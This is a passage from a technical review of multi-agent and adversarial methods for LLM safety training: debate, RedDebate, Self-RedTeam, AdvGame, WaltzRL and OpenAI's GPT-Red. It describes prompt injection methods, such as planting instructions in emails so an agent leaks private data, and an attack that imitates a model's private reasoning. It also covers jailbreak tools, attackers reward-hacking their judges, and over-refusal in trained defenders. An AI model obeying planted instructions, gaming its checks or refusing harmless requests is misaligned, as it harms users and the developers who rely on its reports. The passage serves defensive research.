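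Supporters of multi-agent debate can reply that these experiments mostly test its simplest form. One proposed improvement is to mix different models, so that the agents have different knowledge and make different mistakes. According to Bertalanič and Fortuna, however, Andrea Wynn and colleagues found that debate can lower accuracy even when strong models outnumber weak ones. The group therefore needs a way to tell which agents to trust, and ReConcile, a method for groups of different models, gives more weight to confident ones. This weighting would do little to help the small models in Bertalanič and Fortuna's study. On GSM-Hard, for example, Qwen's average stated confidence before debate was 99.1 out of 100 for right answers and 97.6 for wrong ones.

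Another approach is to preserve disagreement. Kaesberg and colleagues had every agent draft an answer before reading the others, which improved results by up to 3.3%. A second method, which also limited how much the agents communicated, improved them by up to 7.4%. These gains are better evidence for keeping agents independent than for debate. Less contact doesn't always help, though. When each of Bertalanič and Fortuna's ten agents read two others instead of nine, agreement on MMLU-Hard fell from 90% to 82%, but accuracy stayed at 60.7%.

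Developers could also have agents vote first and debate only when the vote is close. This would save tokens on easy questions and would have protected the 56 Ministral teams that started with a correct majority, but it would also lock in wrong majorities. Choi and colleagues tested a related rule that has an agent keep its answer if it matches the majority. With Qwen, this raised the average after two rounds of debate from 73.3% to 76.3%, still slightly below the 76.9% from voting alone.

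With an idealised rule that used the answer key to stop agents from changing a right answer, the average reached 82.9% after five rounds. Developers could not use this rule on questions whose answers are unknown, but the result shows how much a group could gain if something reliably favoured right answers. In debate before a judge, the critic's reward is meant to do this, whereas agents in peer debate have only their own ability to recognise a good argument.

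An easier way to introduce opposition is to tell some agents to disagree. Bertalanič and Fortuna suspect this would make agents attack good reasoning as well as bad, but they haven't tested it.

### RedDebate: arguing about safety

*RedDebate* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2025) tested assigned opposition on harmful requests. Three small models, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3.5-mini, answered each request and discussed their answers for three rounds. A separate model, LlamaGuard, then marked every response as safe or unsafe.

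In the basic version, all the agents had the same role. In a second version, a "devil" agent challenged every response, whether or not it was safe, and an "angel" agent supported it. In a third, a Socratic agent asked the debaters for evidence and pointed out gaps in their reasoning. No agent received a reward for winning. This setup differs from WaltzRL, which trains two models to cooperate on safety.

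The researchers compared these debates with single answers from models working alone and with self-critique, in which a model revised its own response according to a fixed rule. The error rate is the share of responses that LlamaGuard marked unsafe. HarmBench contains direct harmful requests, and CoSafe contains conversations in which the danger is less obvious.

| Method | Error rate on HarmBench | Error rate on CoSafe |
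|---|---|---|
| One answer, alone | 38.7% | 7.4% |
| Self-critique | 15.4% | 8.1% |
| Debate among equals | 28.8% | 6.5% |
| Debate with devil and angel | 24.9% | 5.9% |
| Debate with Socratic agent | 21.0% | 4.5% |
| Socratic agent, plus written lessons and fine-tuning | 6.1% | 2.4% |
| Socratic agent, plus an input filter | 3.6% | 2.5% |

Assigned roles did better than ordinary peer debate on both tests. But the Socratic agent was GPT-4o-mini, a more capable model than the debaters, so some of the advantage may have come from better advice rather than the role. Self-critique beat every form of debate without memory on HarmBench and lost to all of them on CoSafe. Asad and colleagues suggest self-critique had an advantage because its fixed rule came from people and specified directly what the model should fix.

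The last two rows add long-term memory. After any debate with an unsafe response, GPT-4o-mini wrote a lesson about what went wrong. In one version, the system showed relevant lessons to the agents in later debates and trained the agents on them. In the other, it turned the lessons into a filter that rejected similar requests before any agent could answer. These additions reduced errors more than debate did, but self-critique was tested without memory, so the experiment can't show whether debate was necessary. A model could learn from its own labelled mistakes in much the same way without debate.

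The filter's results also leave out responses with technical errors, which made up 25% of Phi's responses on HarmBench. Asad and colleagues report that agents with memory rarely refused safe general questions, but this is an easy test of over-refusal, which is more likely on harmless requests that sound dangerous.

The figures above come from the 2025 version of *RedDebate*. A revised version appeared at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2026.

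The debates also made some safe agents unsafe. Llama and Phi sometimes refused briefly, then gave a harmful answer when another agent questioned or challenged them. This happened most often with the devil and angel. Such cases would be useful to a developer looking for hidden weaknesses, but a system that used the same debate to answer the public could give harmful answers that a single model would have avoided.

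## Attacker and defender trained together, and a cooperative rival

RedDebate told some agents to challenge every response, but no agent learned to attack. Three other methods use reinforcement learning to train a second agent along with the model they are meant to protect. In Self-RedTeam and AdvGame, the second agent is an attacker that learns to make the model fail. In WaltzRL, it is an adviser that receives a higher reward when the model's answers improve.

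All three methods try to avoid over-refusal, because a model can easily become safe by refusing anything that sounds dangerous. Liu and colleagues give an extreme example in their comparison of Self-RedTeam with other defences. Latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activity rather than its prompts during training, left Llama-3.1-8B giving harmful answers to only 2.3% of the disguised requests in HarmBench. But the share of XSTest's harmless but dangerous-sounding questions that the model answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%.

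### One model in both roles

Self-RedTeam starts each round with a seed prompt, a plain request from the WildJailbreak dataset. Half of the 26,000 seeds are harmful, and half are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. For example, one seed asks for a program that deletes government files and another for a program that reads public ones. The attacker tries to rewrite a harmful seed so that it hides the danger, or a harmless seed so that it looks suspicious. The defender reads only the rewritten prompt and answers it. One model plays both roles under different instructions, and in each role it reasons in private before it writes.

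A classifier called WildGuard then decides whether the prompt was harmful, whether the response was harmful and whether the response was a refusal. If *h* is the reward for avoiding harm and *f* is the reward for refusing at the right time, the defender's score is:

| Prompt | Response | Defender's score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | h + f |
| Harmful | Harmless, but not a refusal | h − f |
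| Harmful | Harmful | −h − f |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | h + f |
| Harmless | Refusal | h − f |
| Harmless | Harmful | −h + f |

The attacker receives the negative of this score. It also receives the small formatting reward, plus a faithfulness reward if its version matches the seed in being harmful or harmless.

With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, a defender that always refuses averages h, while one that tells them apart averages h + f. The faithfulness reward preserves this balance by discouraging the attacker from turning harmless seeds into harmful prompts. Half of the seeds go to the defender unchanged so that it can still handle plain requests.

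Sharing one model saves memory, but the model has to learn from opposite rewards. Liu and colleagues therefore compare each role's results only with other results for the same role. SPIRAL uses separate baselines for much the same purpose.

### What the safety theorem proves

The theorem behind Self-RedTeam uses a simpler game. An unsafe response scores −1, a refusal scores 0, and a safe response can score up to 1 if it is also useful. The attacker tries to minimize the score. According to the theorem, at a Nash equilibrium the defender responds safely to every possible prompt.

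To prove this, suppose the equilibrium defender gave an unsafe response to some prompt. An attacker could then send that prompt every time and hold the score to −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the equilibrium score would also be −1. But the defender could raise its score to 0 by refusing everything, and at an equilibrium neither player can gain by changing its strategy.

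Refusal provides the safety guarantee, but it also lets a useless model satisfy the theorem. Suppose the attacker sends only harmful prompts for which no response scores above 0, and the defender refuses everything. The defender can't do better against those prompts, and the attacker can't do better because every prompt gets the same refusal. This is an equilibrium in which every response is safe.

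Liu and colleagues deal with this by restricting both players. The attacker must still be able to write harmless prompts, and the defender must not refuse them. They say the theorem applies unchanged to the restricted game. However, the proof relies on a defender that refuses everything, which the restriction forbids. The proof would still work if there were a defender that refused every harmful prompt and safely answered every harmless one. But that defender would have to recognise harmful requests however well the attacker disguised them, which is what the training is supposed to teach.

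The rewards used in training weaken the connection further. If h and f are equal, a harmful response to a harmless prompt scores 0, the same as a refusal, so a score of at least 0 no longer means that the response was safe.

The proof also assumes that the defender always gives the same response to a given prompt, whereas a language model's responses are often partly random. For a prompt that the equilibrium attacker never sends, the argument may require only an average score of 0, which a defender could achieve by giving an unsafe response half the time and a perfect one the other half.

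Even a stronger theorem would depend on the judge and on training reaching an equilibrium. There is fairly good evidence that the defender did not simply learn WildGuard's mistakes. Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with another classifier, Qwen3Guard. When tested with WildGuard, this version did better on most safety tests than the one trained with WildGuard. The defender also improved according to other judges and on tests with fixed labels. These results make it less likely that the defender exploited its judge in the way seen in debate, although the classifiers may share some errors.

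Convergence is harder to establish. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not guarantee it, and their training stops after 200 steps. By then the defender almost always responds harmlessly to its training partner. KataGo was also very strong against its training partner, but it lost almost every game to a new adversary.

### Does the attacker have to learn?

To find out whether self-play helps, Liu and colleagues also trained a defender without an attacker, using the fixed seed prompts. Either kind of training could damage ordinary conversation. For example, Qwen2.5-14B's win rate against GPT-4o on a test of instruction following fell from 36.9% to 21.0% after self-play and to 22.5% after defender-only training. Training on the model's own earlier answers to harmless prompts largely repaired this. The following results include that extra training on both sides. The attack success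 rate is the share of harmful prompts that produce a harmful response, and each entry gives defender-only training first and self-play second:

| Model | Attack success on WildJailbreak | Attack success on HarmBench | Attack success on DAN | Harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65.5%, 53.9% | 19.3%, 17.8% | 32.8%, 33.0% | 98.5%, 96.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.6%, 48.9% | 15.9%, 16.1% | 21.4%, 22.2% | 99.2%, 97.9% |
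| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.5%, 37.2% | 8.4%, 6.4% | 10.4%, 10.6% | 98.8%, 96.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9%, 21.4% | 13.7%, 14.4% | 23.0%, 23.9% | 94.1%, 93.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, safety training removed | 43.2%, 24.0% | 26.0%, 22.1% | 45.2%, 39.6% | 89.4%, 80.6% |

Self-play clearly helped on WildJailbreak, which also supplied the seeds. On HarmBench and DAN, a collection of publicly known attacks, the difference was small for four of the five models and sometimes favoured defender-only training. The self-play defenders also refused slightly more harmless prompts in every case, so some of their advantage may come from greater caution overall.

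The defender-only baseline is also weak because it seems to have trained only on plain requests, while the self-play defender also saw disguised ones. A fairer baseline would include disguised prompts from a fixed attacker, to test whether the defender needs an opponent that learns or just more varied practice. Self-play alone took 44% to 48% longer than defender-only training, but the times were nearly equal for Llama once both included the extra training on ordinary answers.

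There is better evidence that an attacker benefits from a defender that learns. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic, an example of mode collapse. Under self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. By the end, only about 60% of the rewrites from the attacker facing the fixed defender kept the seed's intent.

More varied attacks don't necessarily produce a better defender. Attacks were least varied when the players could not reason in private. Yet with Qwen2.5-14B, self-play without private reasoning produced a defender that did better than the full method's on all four sets of disguised attacks. On HarmBench, for instance, 3.1% of attacks succeeded against it, compared with 6.4% for the full method, and it answered nearly as many harmless prompts. With the two Llama models, however, the defender trained without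 private reasoning refused about half of the harmless prompts.

Liu and colleagues also ran three adaptive attacks, which adjust to the defender's responses. X-Teaming plans an attack over several turns of conversation, PAIR revises a prompt after each failure, and AutoDAN searches for better prompts by changing and recombining earlier ones. Success rates before and after Self-RedTeam were:

| Model | X-Teaming | PAIR | AutoDAN |
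|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88%, 62% | 29.7%, 14.8% | 51.8%, 45.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88%, 80% | 30.5%, 18.5% | 55.5%, 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76%, 66% | 21.8%, 10.8% | 17.0%, 10.5% |

The defenders improved against all three attacks, but X-Teaming still succeeded most of the time. Self-RedTeam trains only on single prompts, which may explain why attacks spread over several turns remain effective. The results don't include defender-only training, so they can't show that a learning attacker made the defender better at resisting adaptive attacks.

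### When opposition rewards gibberish

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) argue that attacker and defender should not have exactly opposite goals. Their method, AdvGame, judges the defender's responses to harmless requests by how well they comply, and its responses to harmful requests by how well they deflect, which means engaging with the person and offering safe, related information.

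An attacker whose reward is the exact opposite of the defender's can win by making the defender write gibberish, which is neither a good deflection nor a useful answer. This may be much easier than getting a harmful answer, and the defender learns little from it about harmful requests. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker more when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one, so the attacker tries to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other.

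Suppose a judge scores deflection and compliance from 0 to 10, and the request is harmful:

| Response | Defender's score | Attacker's score under exact opposition | Attacker's score after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good deflection | 9 | −9 | 1 |
| Full answer | 1 | −1 | 9 |
| Gibberish | 1 | −1 | 1 |

When the players' scores are exactly opposed, the attacker does equally well with gibberish and a full answer, so it may produce whichever is easier. After the swap, only the full answer earns it a good score. The players' scores then add up to 10 for the first two responses but 2 for gibberish. The game is non-zero-sum because both players do badly when the conversation breaks down.

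Whether this problem affects Self-RedTeam depends on how its classifier, WildGuard, treats gibberish. If WildGuard labels gibberish as harmless and not a refusal, the defender gets the full reward for answering a harmless prompt with it. The attacker would then have no reason to provoke gibberish, but the game reward wouldn't discourage the defender from writing it.

A similar problem had come up in 2020, when Dennis, Jaques and colleagues trained an adversary to design mazes for a learning agent in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. An adversary that earns a reward whenever the learner fails can simply build mazes with no way out. Their method, PAIRED, adds a second agent that works with the adversary, and rewards the adversary with

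second agent's score − learner's score.

The reward for an impossible maze is 0 because both agents fail. If the second agent solves a maze 80% of the time and the learner solves it 30% of the time, the reward is 0.5, the difference between the two rates. SPADE uses the same idea when it compares a solver's results with and without a hint.

PAIRED also shows that developers can fix the problem without giving up exact opposition. The learner can shrink the difference in scores by improving, while the adversary tries to increase it, so their interests are still opposed. AdvGame's swap is simpler because it needs no third agent, but it loses the general guarantee that equilibrium provides in a zero-sum game. That loss matters because an attacker outside training may be satisfied with making a system produce gibberish.

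### Is the defender like the guard?

The guard in the earlier example had to choose a site before the attacker struck, but a language model sees the prompt before it responds.

Paulus and colleagues use this fact to prove that AdvGame has a single equilibrium when training also penalises each model for moving far from its starting point. The defender's best response to a prompt doesn't depend on which other prompts the attacker sends, so the attacker is useful mainly for choosing which prompts the defender practises on. If old weaknesses return during training, the cause is the model's limited ability to learn and generalise, not the structure of the game.

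However, the proof assumes that the best defender knows the original seed, while the real defender sees only the attacker's version. If an attacker can disguise a harmful and a harmless request in nearly the same words, the defender has to risk either helping with the harmful one or refusing the harmless one. Its position is then much closer to the guard's, and more practice will not remove both risks.

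### Separate weights and pairwise judgments

AdvGame uses separate models for the attacker and defender. Paulus and colleagues argue that a model that can write harmful attacks when given the right instructions is necessarily unsafe as a defender. Opposite goals may also interfere with each other in shared weights, for example by teaching the attacker to refuse. Google DeepMind's debate experiment raised a similar concern about shared weights. No experiment in the AdvGame paper isolates the effect of sharing weights, so its size is unknown.

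Using separate models also lets developers choose a more suitable attacker. The ordinary version of Llama-3.1-8B refused to write attacks, so Paulus and colleagues used a version without safety training. The trained attacker can also test other models. With ten attempts per request, it succeeded on 55.6% of HarmBench requests against the original Qwen2.5-7B.

The judge in AdvGame compares two responses instead of scoring each one separately. Earlier research had found that language models are better at choosing between two answers than at giving accurate scores. An answer that deserves 7 out of 10 may get 6 in one context and 8 in another, but a judge comparing two answers only has to decide which is better.

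For each seed, the attacker writes two prompts and the defender writes two responses to each. The judge picks the better response to each prompt, then compares the two winning responses to decide which prompt was the better attack. A prompt that changes the seed's meaning loses automatically to one that keeps it. Because the judge compares only the winning responses, the attacker trains against a slightly better defender than the current one.

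Training then makes each winner more likely relative to its loser. For a winner *w* and loser *l*, the standard version minimises

−log σ(β · log[(π(w) / π₀(w)) / (π(l) / π₀(l))]),

where π gives the current model's probabilities, π₀ gives the starting model's, β is 0.1, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The loss falls when the winner's probability has grown more than the loser's since the start. This method is direct preference optimization, or DPO, and AdvGame applies it to both players.

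### How much of AdvGame's advantage comes from the game?

Paulus and colleagues compared AdvGame with Self-RedTeam on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used GPT-4o to decide whether a response was harmful, so the figures differ from those in the Self-RedTeam paper. TAP, like PAIR, repeatedly revises readable prompts. GCG uses the model's internal calculations to search for text that is often unreadable. The first seven rows give attack success rates, except for the harmless prompts, and Arena-Hard measures the quality of answers to ordinary requests:

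| Test | Qwen: original | Qwen: Self-RedTeam | Qwen: AdvGame | Llama: original | Llama: Self-RedTeam | Llama: AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 31.6% | 16.8% | 4.7% | 25.0% | 14.9% | 7.4% |
| WildJailbreak | 69.6% | 41.1% | 8.5% | 58.6% | 11.5% | 6.4% |
| DAN | 36.3% | 36.3% | 10.3% | 49.3% | 32.3% | 42.0% |
| PAIR | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% | 42.5% | 23.7% | 9.1% |
| TAP | 48.8% | 40.3% | 10.0% | 49.0% | 34.5% | 12.8% |
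| GCG | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% | 42.8% | 25.3% | 24.4% |
| Harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered | 100.0% | 98.4% | 94.4% | 98.8% | 72.8% | 69.9% |
| Arena-Hard | 55.5 | 52.2 | 61.3 | 33.6 | 13.6 | 41.0 |

AdvGame did much better against PAIR and TAP, and it kept or improved the quality of ordinary answers on Arena-Hard. It had no clear advantage against GCG, whose attacks are not the readable kind AdvGame was designed to handle.

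The comparison doesn't show that a non-zero-sum game is better than a zero-sum one, because AdvGame also had separate models, a larger judge and a different training method. Its runs could use up to 768 H200 chip-hours (sixteen chips for 48 hours), while Self-RedTeam's used 8 to 16 (four chips for two to four hours). No experiment replaced the swapped goals with exactly opposite ones while keeping everything else the same. The argument about gibberish is convincing, but the paper does not measure how much the repair contributes.

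The experiments with Qwen2.5-7B do show which other parts mattered:

| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Full AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker learns only the required format | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores responses one at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| No averaged models | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |
| Reinforcement learning on scores instead of DPO | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |

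The third row gives the comparison missing from Self-RedTeam, with an attacker that rewrites prompts but doesn't learn to make them more effective. Training against this attacker achieved 98% of the full method's reduction in attack success on HarmBench, 87% on WildJailbreak and 82% on DAN. A learning attacker still helped, cutting the remaining failures on WildJailbreak by about half. It might matter more against PAIR and TAP, but the published comparison of fixed and learning attackers covers only stored prompts.

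Averaging the models made a larger difference. AdvGame keeps a running average of each player's weights during training, and the averaged players write the prompts and responses that both sides learn from. The averaged defender is also the final model. This use of averaging resembles fictitious play, although averaging weights is not the same as averaging strategies. Without averaging, the players respond more strongly to each other's latest changes, and training becomes unstable.

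A judge that scored responses separately gave both players higher rewards, but the resulting defender was less safe. A smaller judge also gave higher rewards, which Paulus and colleagues interpret as another possible sign of reward hacking. Higher rewards therefore don't necessarily mean a better defender.

AdvGame's results are less reassuring for Llama than for Qwen. It reduced the success rate of DAN attacks, which are public, only from 49.3% to 42.0%. Three other defences, which Paulus and colleagues tested on the closely related Llama-3-8B, brought this rate to 1% or less. Jaques had expected such an attacker to cover every kind of attack eventually, but this one apparently barely covered a well-known kind. Longer training might have helped.

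Llama also answered 29 percentage points fewer of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts than before. Paulus and colleagues attribute the drop to the attacker, which they think was too weak to write convincing examples of harmless requests that look harmful. If so, over-refusal is partly a failure of red-teaming, because the defender needs an attacker that can find unnecessary refusals as well as dangerous answers. When the attacker can't, developers could supply more of these examples themselves.

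The other defences had similar trouble. Almost no attacks in these tests succeeded against LifelongSA, which trains an attacker and defender in alternating rounds, so it would look like the best method on that measure alone. But it answered only 11.2% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts.

### A second agent that helps

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) replace the attacker with an adviser in *The Alignment Waltz*. In their method, WaltzRL, a conversation agent answers a prompt, and a feedback agent decides whether the response is unsafe or an unnecessary refusal. If the response is either, the feedback agent explains what to change, and the conversation agent writes a new one. Both agents start as copies of Llama-3.1-8B and train on stored attacks and on harmless prompts that models tend to refuse.

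The conversation agent earns 1 if its response is safe and not an over-refusal, and 0 otherwise. The feedback agent's main reward is the improvement

D = conversation agent's reward after feedback − its reward before feedback.

If feedback turns an unnecessary refusal into a useful answer, D is 1. If the response was already good and the feedback ruins it, D is −1. The full reward is

α · D · L + λ · L + γ · F,

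where L is 1 if the feedback agent classified the first response correctly and 0 if it didn't, F is 1 if it used the right format, and α, λ and γ are weights.

Training has two stages. In the first, the conversation agent stays fixed while the feedback agent learns to recognise bad responses and give useful advice. In the second, both agents learn, and λ is set to 0 to remove the reward for correct labels. By then most first responses are good, so keeping that reward might teach the feedback agent to approve everything.

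The feedback agent can ruin a good response only if it has wrongly classified that response as bad. L is then 0, which cancels the formula's penalty of −1. In the second stage, a false alarm therefore receives the same reward as correctly leaving a good response alone. This may partly explain why the feedback agent intervened on 43.1% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench after both stages, compared with 29.9% after the first stage alone.

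### What the adviser adds

Zhang and colleagues measured the share of attacks that produced unsafe content, averaged over three collections, and the share of harmless prompts that the system refused, averaged over two. They also tested a safeguard, a separate model that replaces anything it considers unsafe with a refusal:

| Method | Attack success rate | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.5% | 25.7% |
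| Original model with safeguard | 9.0% | 29.8% |
| Conversation agent trained alone | 12.2% | 8.6% |
| Conversation agent trained alone, with safeguard | 5.3% | 14.9% |
| Both agents, without training | 13.4% | 12.7% |
| WaltzRL | 3.7% | 7.6% |

The safeguard made the models safer but increased over-refusal, because it can only block a response. WaltzRL improved both measures by revising responses instead. The attack success rate fell from 39.0% to 4.6% on WildJailbreak, and the over-refusal rate fell from 45.3% to 9.9% on OR-Bench.

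The fairest comparison is with the conversation agent trained alone. That training accounts for nearly all of the fall in over-refusal, so the adviser mainly helped against attacks, cutting their success rate from 12.2% to 3.7%. Part of this benefit may come from having a second model check the response, but the second model also has to explain its decision. When Zhang and colleagues gave the untrained conversation agent a standard sentence based on the correct labels, attack success was 7.0% and over-refusal was 16.6%. Telling a cautious model that a refusal is unnecessary is apparently not enough to make it answer, but giving it a reason can help.

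Training the conversation and feedback agents together was better than training only the feedback agent, which resulted in 5.1% attack success and 14.2% over-refusal. Rewarding the feedback agent for a good final response, instead of for improving the response, raised attack success to 8.4% but lowered over-refusal slightly, to 6.7%.

WaltzRL takes more computation to run after training than the competitive methods do. A developer can discard Self-RedTeam's attacker role or AdvGame's attacker and use only the defender, but WaltzRL keeps both of its agents. Its feedback agent reads every response and writes out its reasoning before deciding whether to intervene. Only 6.7% of ordinary requests in one test led to a revision, and the rate was below 50% even on difficult safety prompts. Zhang and colleagues consider the delay similar to that of an ordinary safeguard.

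Using both agents may also make attacks harder, because an attacker has to get past the feedback agent as well as the conversation agent. The main experiments test this only with stored prompts. An attacker that adapted to both agents might find prompts that fool both, especially since they began as copies of the same model.

### Competition and cooperation on equal terms

None of these three papers compares WaltzRL directly with Self-RedTeam or AdvGame. All three test Llama-3.1-8B on harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, but they report different attack success rates for the model before any new training: 67.5% (Liu and colleagues), 58.6% (Paulus and colleagues) and 39.0% (Zhang and colleagues). Differences in testing and judging can therefore affect a comparison across papers more than differences between the trained systems do.

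A direct comparison would also have to account for WaltzRL's second model, for example by giving the competitive defenders a safeguard or a chance to revise their responses, so that each system used about the same amount of computation per answer. It would need to test every system on new adaptive attacks and on harmless prompts that none of them had seen in training.

Even then, the systems would differ in more than whether the agents compete. The attackers in Self-RedTeam and AdvGame create new prompts, while WaltzRL's feedback agent comments on responses to stored ones. To isolate the effect of opposition, researchers could have the same second agent write prompts in a competitive and a cooperative condition. They would reward it more in the competitive condition when the defender failed, and more in the cooperative condition when practice on its prompts made the defender better at handling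 new ones.

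## GPT-Red: red-teaming by self-play at production scale

Self-RedTeam, AdvGame and WaltzRL were experiments on fairly small research models. In July 2026 OpenAI reported using a similar contest to protect GPT-5.6, the flagship commercial model it released that month. *GPT-Red* describes an attacker of the same name, whose attacks OpenAI used to train GPT-5.6. OpenAI says training the attacker took roughly as much compute as the reinforcement learning stage of its recent GPT-5 models. It calls this the largest safety training run anyone has documented, but doesn't give the exact amount of compute.

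GPT-Red mostly practises prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model will read, so that the model follows them instead of those from its developer or user. A direct injection comes in the user's message, while an indirect one comes in an email, web page, file or other content the model opens during a task.

OpenAI reported earlier that automated red-teamers often repeated known attacks or produced new ones that didn't work. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) then described using reinforcement learning to find weaknesses in the company's browser agent. GPT-Red extends this approach to many kinds of tasks and many defenders.

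### One round of training

Each round starts with an ordinary task, often one that OpenAI already uses to train its models, such as researching a question on the web or fixing a program. The training system picks a defender to do the task, a place where an outsider could have written something, and a goal for the attacker. For example, the attacker might edit the body of an email to make the defender send private data to an outside address. The attacker can change only that email, or in other tasks a single search result or a few unimportant files. It can't change the user's instructions.

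GPT-Red then drafts an attack and tries it on the defender. It often sees everything the defender did, along with the probabilities the defender gave to the words it wrote. These probabilities can show that an attack nearly worked. GPT-Red can also write programs that test many variations at once. These trials don't count towards the result. GPT-Red submits one final attack when it judges the attack good enough or runs out of time.

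Programs and language models check that the final attack follows the rules, and an invalid attack earns a reward of 0. The system inserts a valid attack in the chosen place, and the defender continues from there. The system then scores both sides and updates both models.

Feedback from the defender makes a large difference even when the attacker has no special training. OpenAI gave an ordinary frozen model a fixed number of queries to the defender. The model succeeded more often when it revised its attack after each response than when it made independent attempts, and the advantage grew with the number of queries.

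### Why the defender must finish its task

The attacker usually succeeds if the defender carries out the planted instruction. The defender succeeds only if it ignores the instruction and also completes the user's task. With rewards of 0 and 1, the possible results would be:

| What the defender does | Attacker's reward | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the attack and finishes the task | 0 | 1 |
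| Ignores the attack but doesn't finish the task | 0 | 0 |
| Follows the attack | 1 | 0 |

The players' rewards don't always add up to the same amount, so the game is non-zero-sum. If OpenAI rewarded the defender just for resisting attacks, the defender could win by never opening an email. If it rewarded the attacker whenever the user's task failed, the attacker could win by replacing a web page with nonsense. AdvGame swapped its players' goals to avoid a similar problem.

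Other parts of the training are closer to zero-sum. In many direct injection tasks, a program checks whether the defender kept a rule, such as never revealing a secret number, and the attacker succeeds only if the defender fails. The training also includes some jailbreaks, which are attempts to get harmful content from a model. A grader scores how close the response comes to the most harmful possible answer, and the attacker tries to raise this score while the defender tries to lower it. OpenAI rejects jailbreaks in which the attacker supplies the harmful content and asks only for a translation, because the response would give the attacker nothing new.

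The attackers still learned to exploit their judges, often by finding requests on which the checking program disagreed with a sensible reading of the rule. In one example, the rule banned symbols and pictograms, the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the program counted the Chinese characters as a violation. A defender that learns to resist this attack has mostly learned about a mistake in the program. One of OpenAI's six published tests of direct injections consists of attacks that exploit such ambiguities, so some of the improvement OpenAI measured may come from learning about such mistakes.

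### Does the attacker have to learn?

OpenAI compared three attackers, using direct injections and a smaller GPT-5 model as the defender. One attacker learned through self-play. The other two were frozen models, and only one of them could try its attacks on the defender first. The defender that trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and became the most robust to held-out attacks.

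This comparison, which many of the earlier studies lack, favours competition. But it is one experiment on one kind of attack, and OpenAI doesn't say whether the three conditions used equal compute. The size of the advantage also matters, because in AdvGame an attacker that learned only the required format produced most of the benefit on stored attacks.

OpenAI also trained attackers against a defender that did not learn. These attackers became good at beating that defender, but they did worse against others and were more likely to settle on one kind of attack. The paper mentions this result without showing the data, though Self-RedTeam's attacks also became less varied when its attacker trained against a fixed defender.

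When the attacker and defender both learned, the attacker's success rate fell each time the defender learned to resist its current strategy, then recovered when the attacker found another. Two models cycling through old strategies without improving overall could produce the same pattern, so OpenAI tested saved attackers against defenders from earlier and later in training. Later attackers were almost always better against every defender, and the defender's robustness to held-out attacks rose fairly steadily. Both sides therefore seem to have improved in this experiment.

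### One defender or many

A single learning defender kept the attacks varied in Self-RedTeam, but in OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks against such a defender. OpenAI got more variety by using many defenders that were robust to different attacks, because the attacker then had to find each one's weakness. This population of defenders mainly makes the attacker more versatile, whereas AlphaStar's league used a population to make its main agents harder to beat.

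OpenAI illustrated this by training an early attacker against nine frozen defenders. Attacks that had worked on one defender did not always succeed when replayed against the other eight, so the attacker had evidently learned to fit its attacks to the defender. However, the paper gives no comparable result for an attacker trained against only one defender, so this test doesn't measure how much variety the population added.

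### GPT-Red and human attackers

The final GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5's weights and trained against a range of OpenAI's models, up to and including GPT-5.5. OpenAI then tested it on scenarios from a public competition in late 2025, in which people tried to plant instructions in material that AI agents read. According to OpenAI's post *GPT-Red*, the attacker model succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people.

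Some of this lead comes from being able to try attacks on the defender first. An ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it wrote a single attack, and much better when it could test its attacks. GPT-Red did better still, so its training also helped. OpenAI also had both models try to steal data from a coding agent in ten new scenarios. They made similar progress on the easier ones, but GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks.

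GPT-Red also defeated a system in real use, an AI agent built by Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

Human attackers still have some advantages. GPT-Red is usually given a goal and a place to put its attack, whereas a person can look for a place that the developers never considered. According to the paper, people may also find new scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) reports that it is also weak at attacks that need a back-and-forth conversation, and not yet very good at using images. OpenAI sometimes gives it an attack that a person invented and asks it for all the variations.

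One of the most effective attacks GPT-Red learned was to write text that imitates the defender's private reasoning, so that the defender treats a planted conclusion as its own. A human team with no connection to OpenAI independently devised a very similar attack at around the same time, for a hackathon that OpenAI had launched in August 2025. OpenAI told MIT Technology Review that GPT-Red found it first.

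### What GPT-5.6 learned from the attacks

OpenAI finished training GPT-Red before using it to write attacks for GPT-5.6 to train on. GPT-5.6 therefore faced a fixed opponent, although self-play had made that opponent unusually strong. OpenAI had used weaker versions of the attacker on previous models, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper and GPT-5.3 according to the post. The two sides take turns improving from one release to the next, much like KataGo and its adversaries in the nine rounds of attack and defence.

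The main results for GPT-5.6 were:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red writes new attacks for the competition scenarios | Under 4% of attempts succeed |
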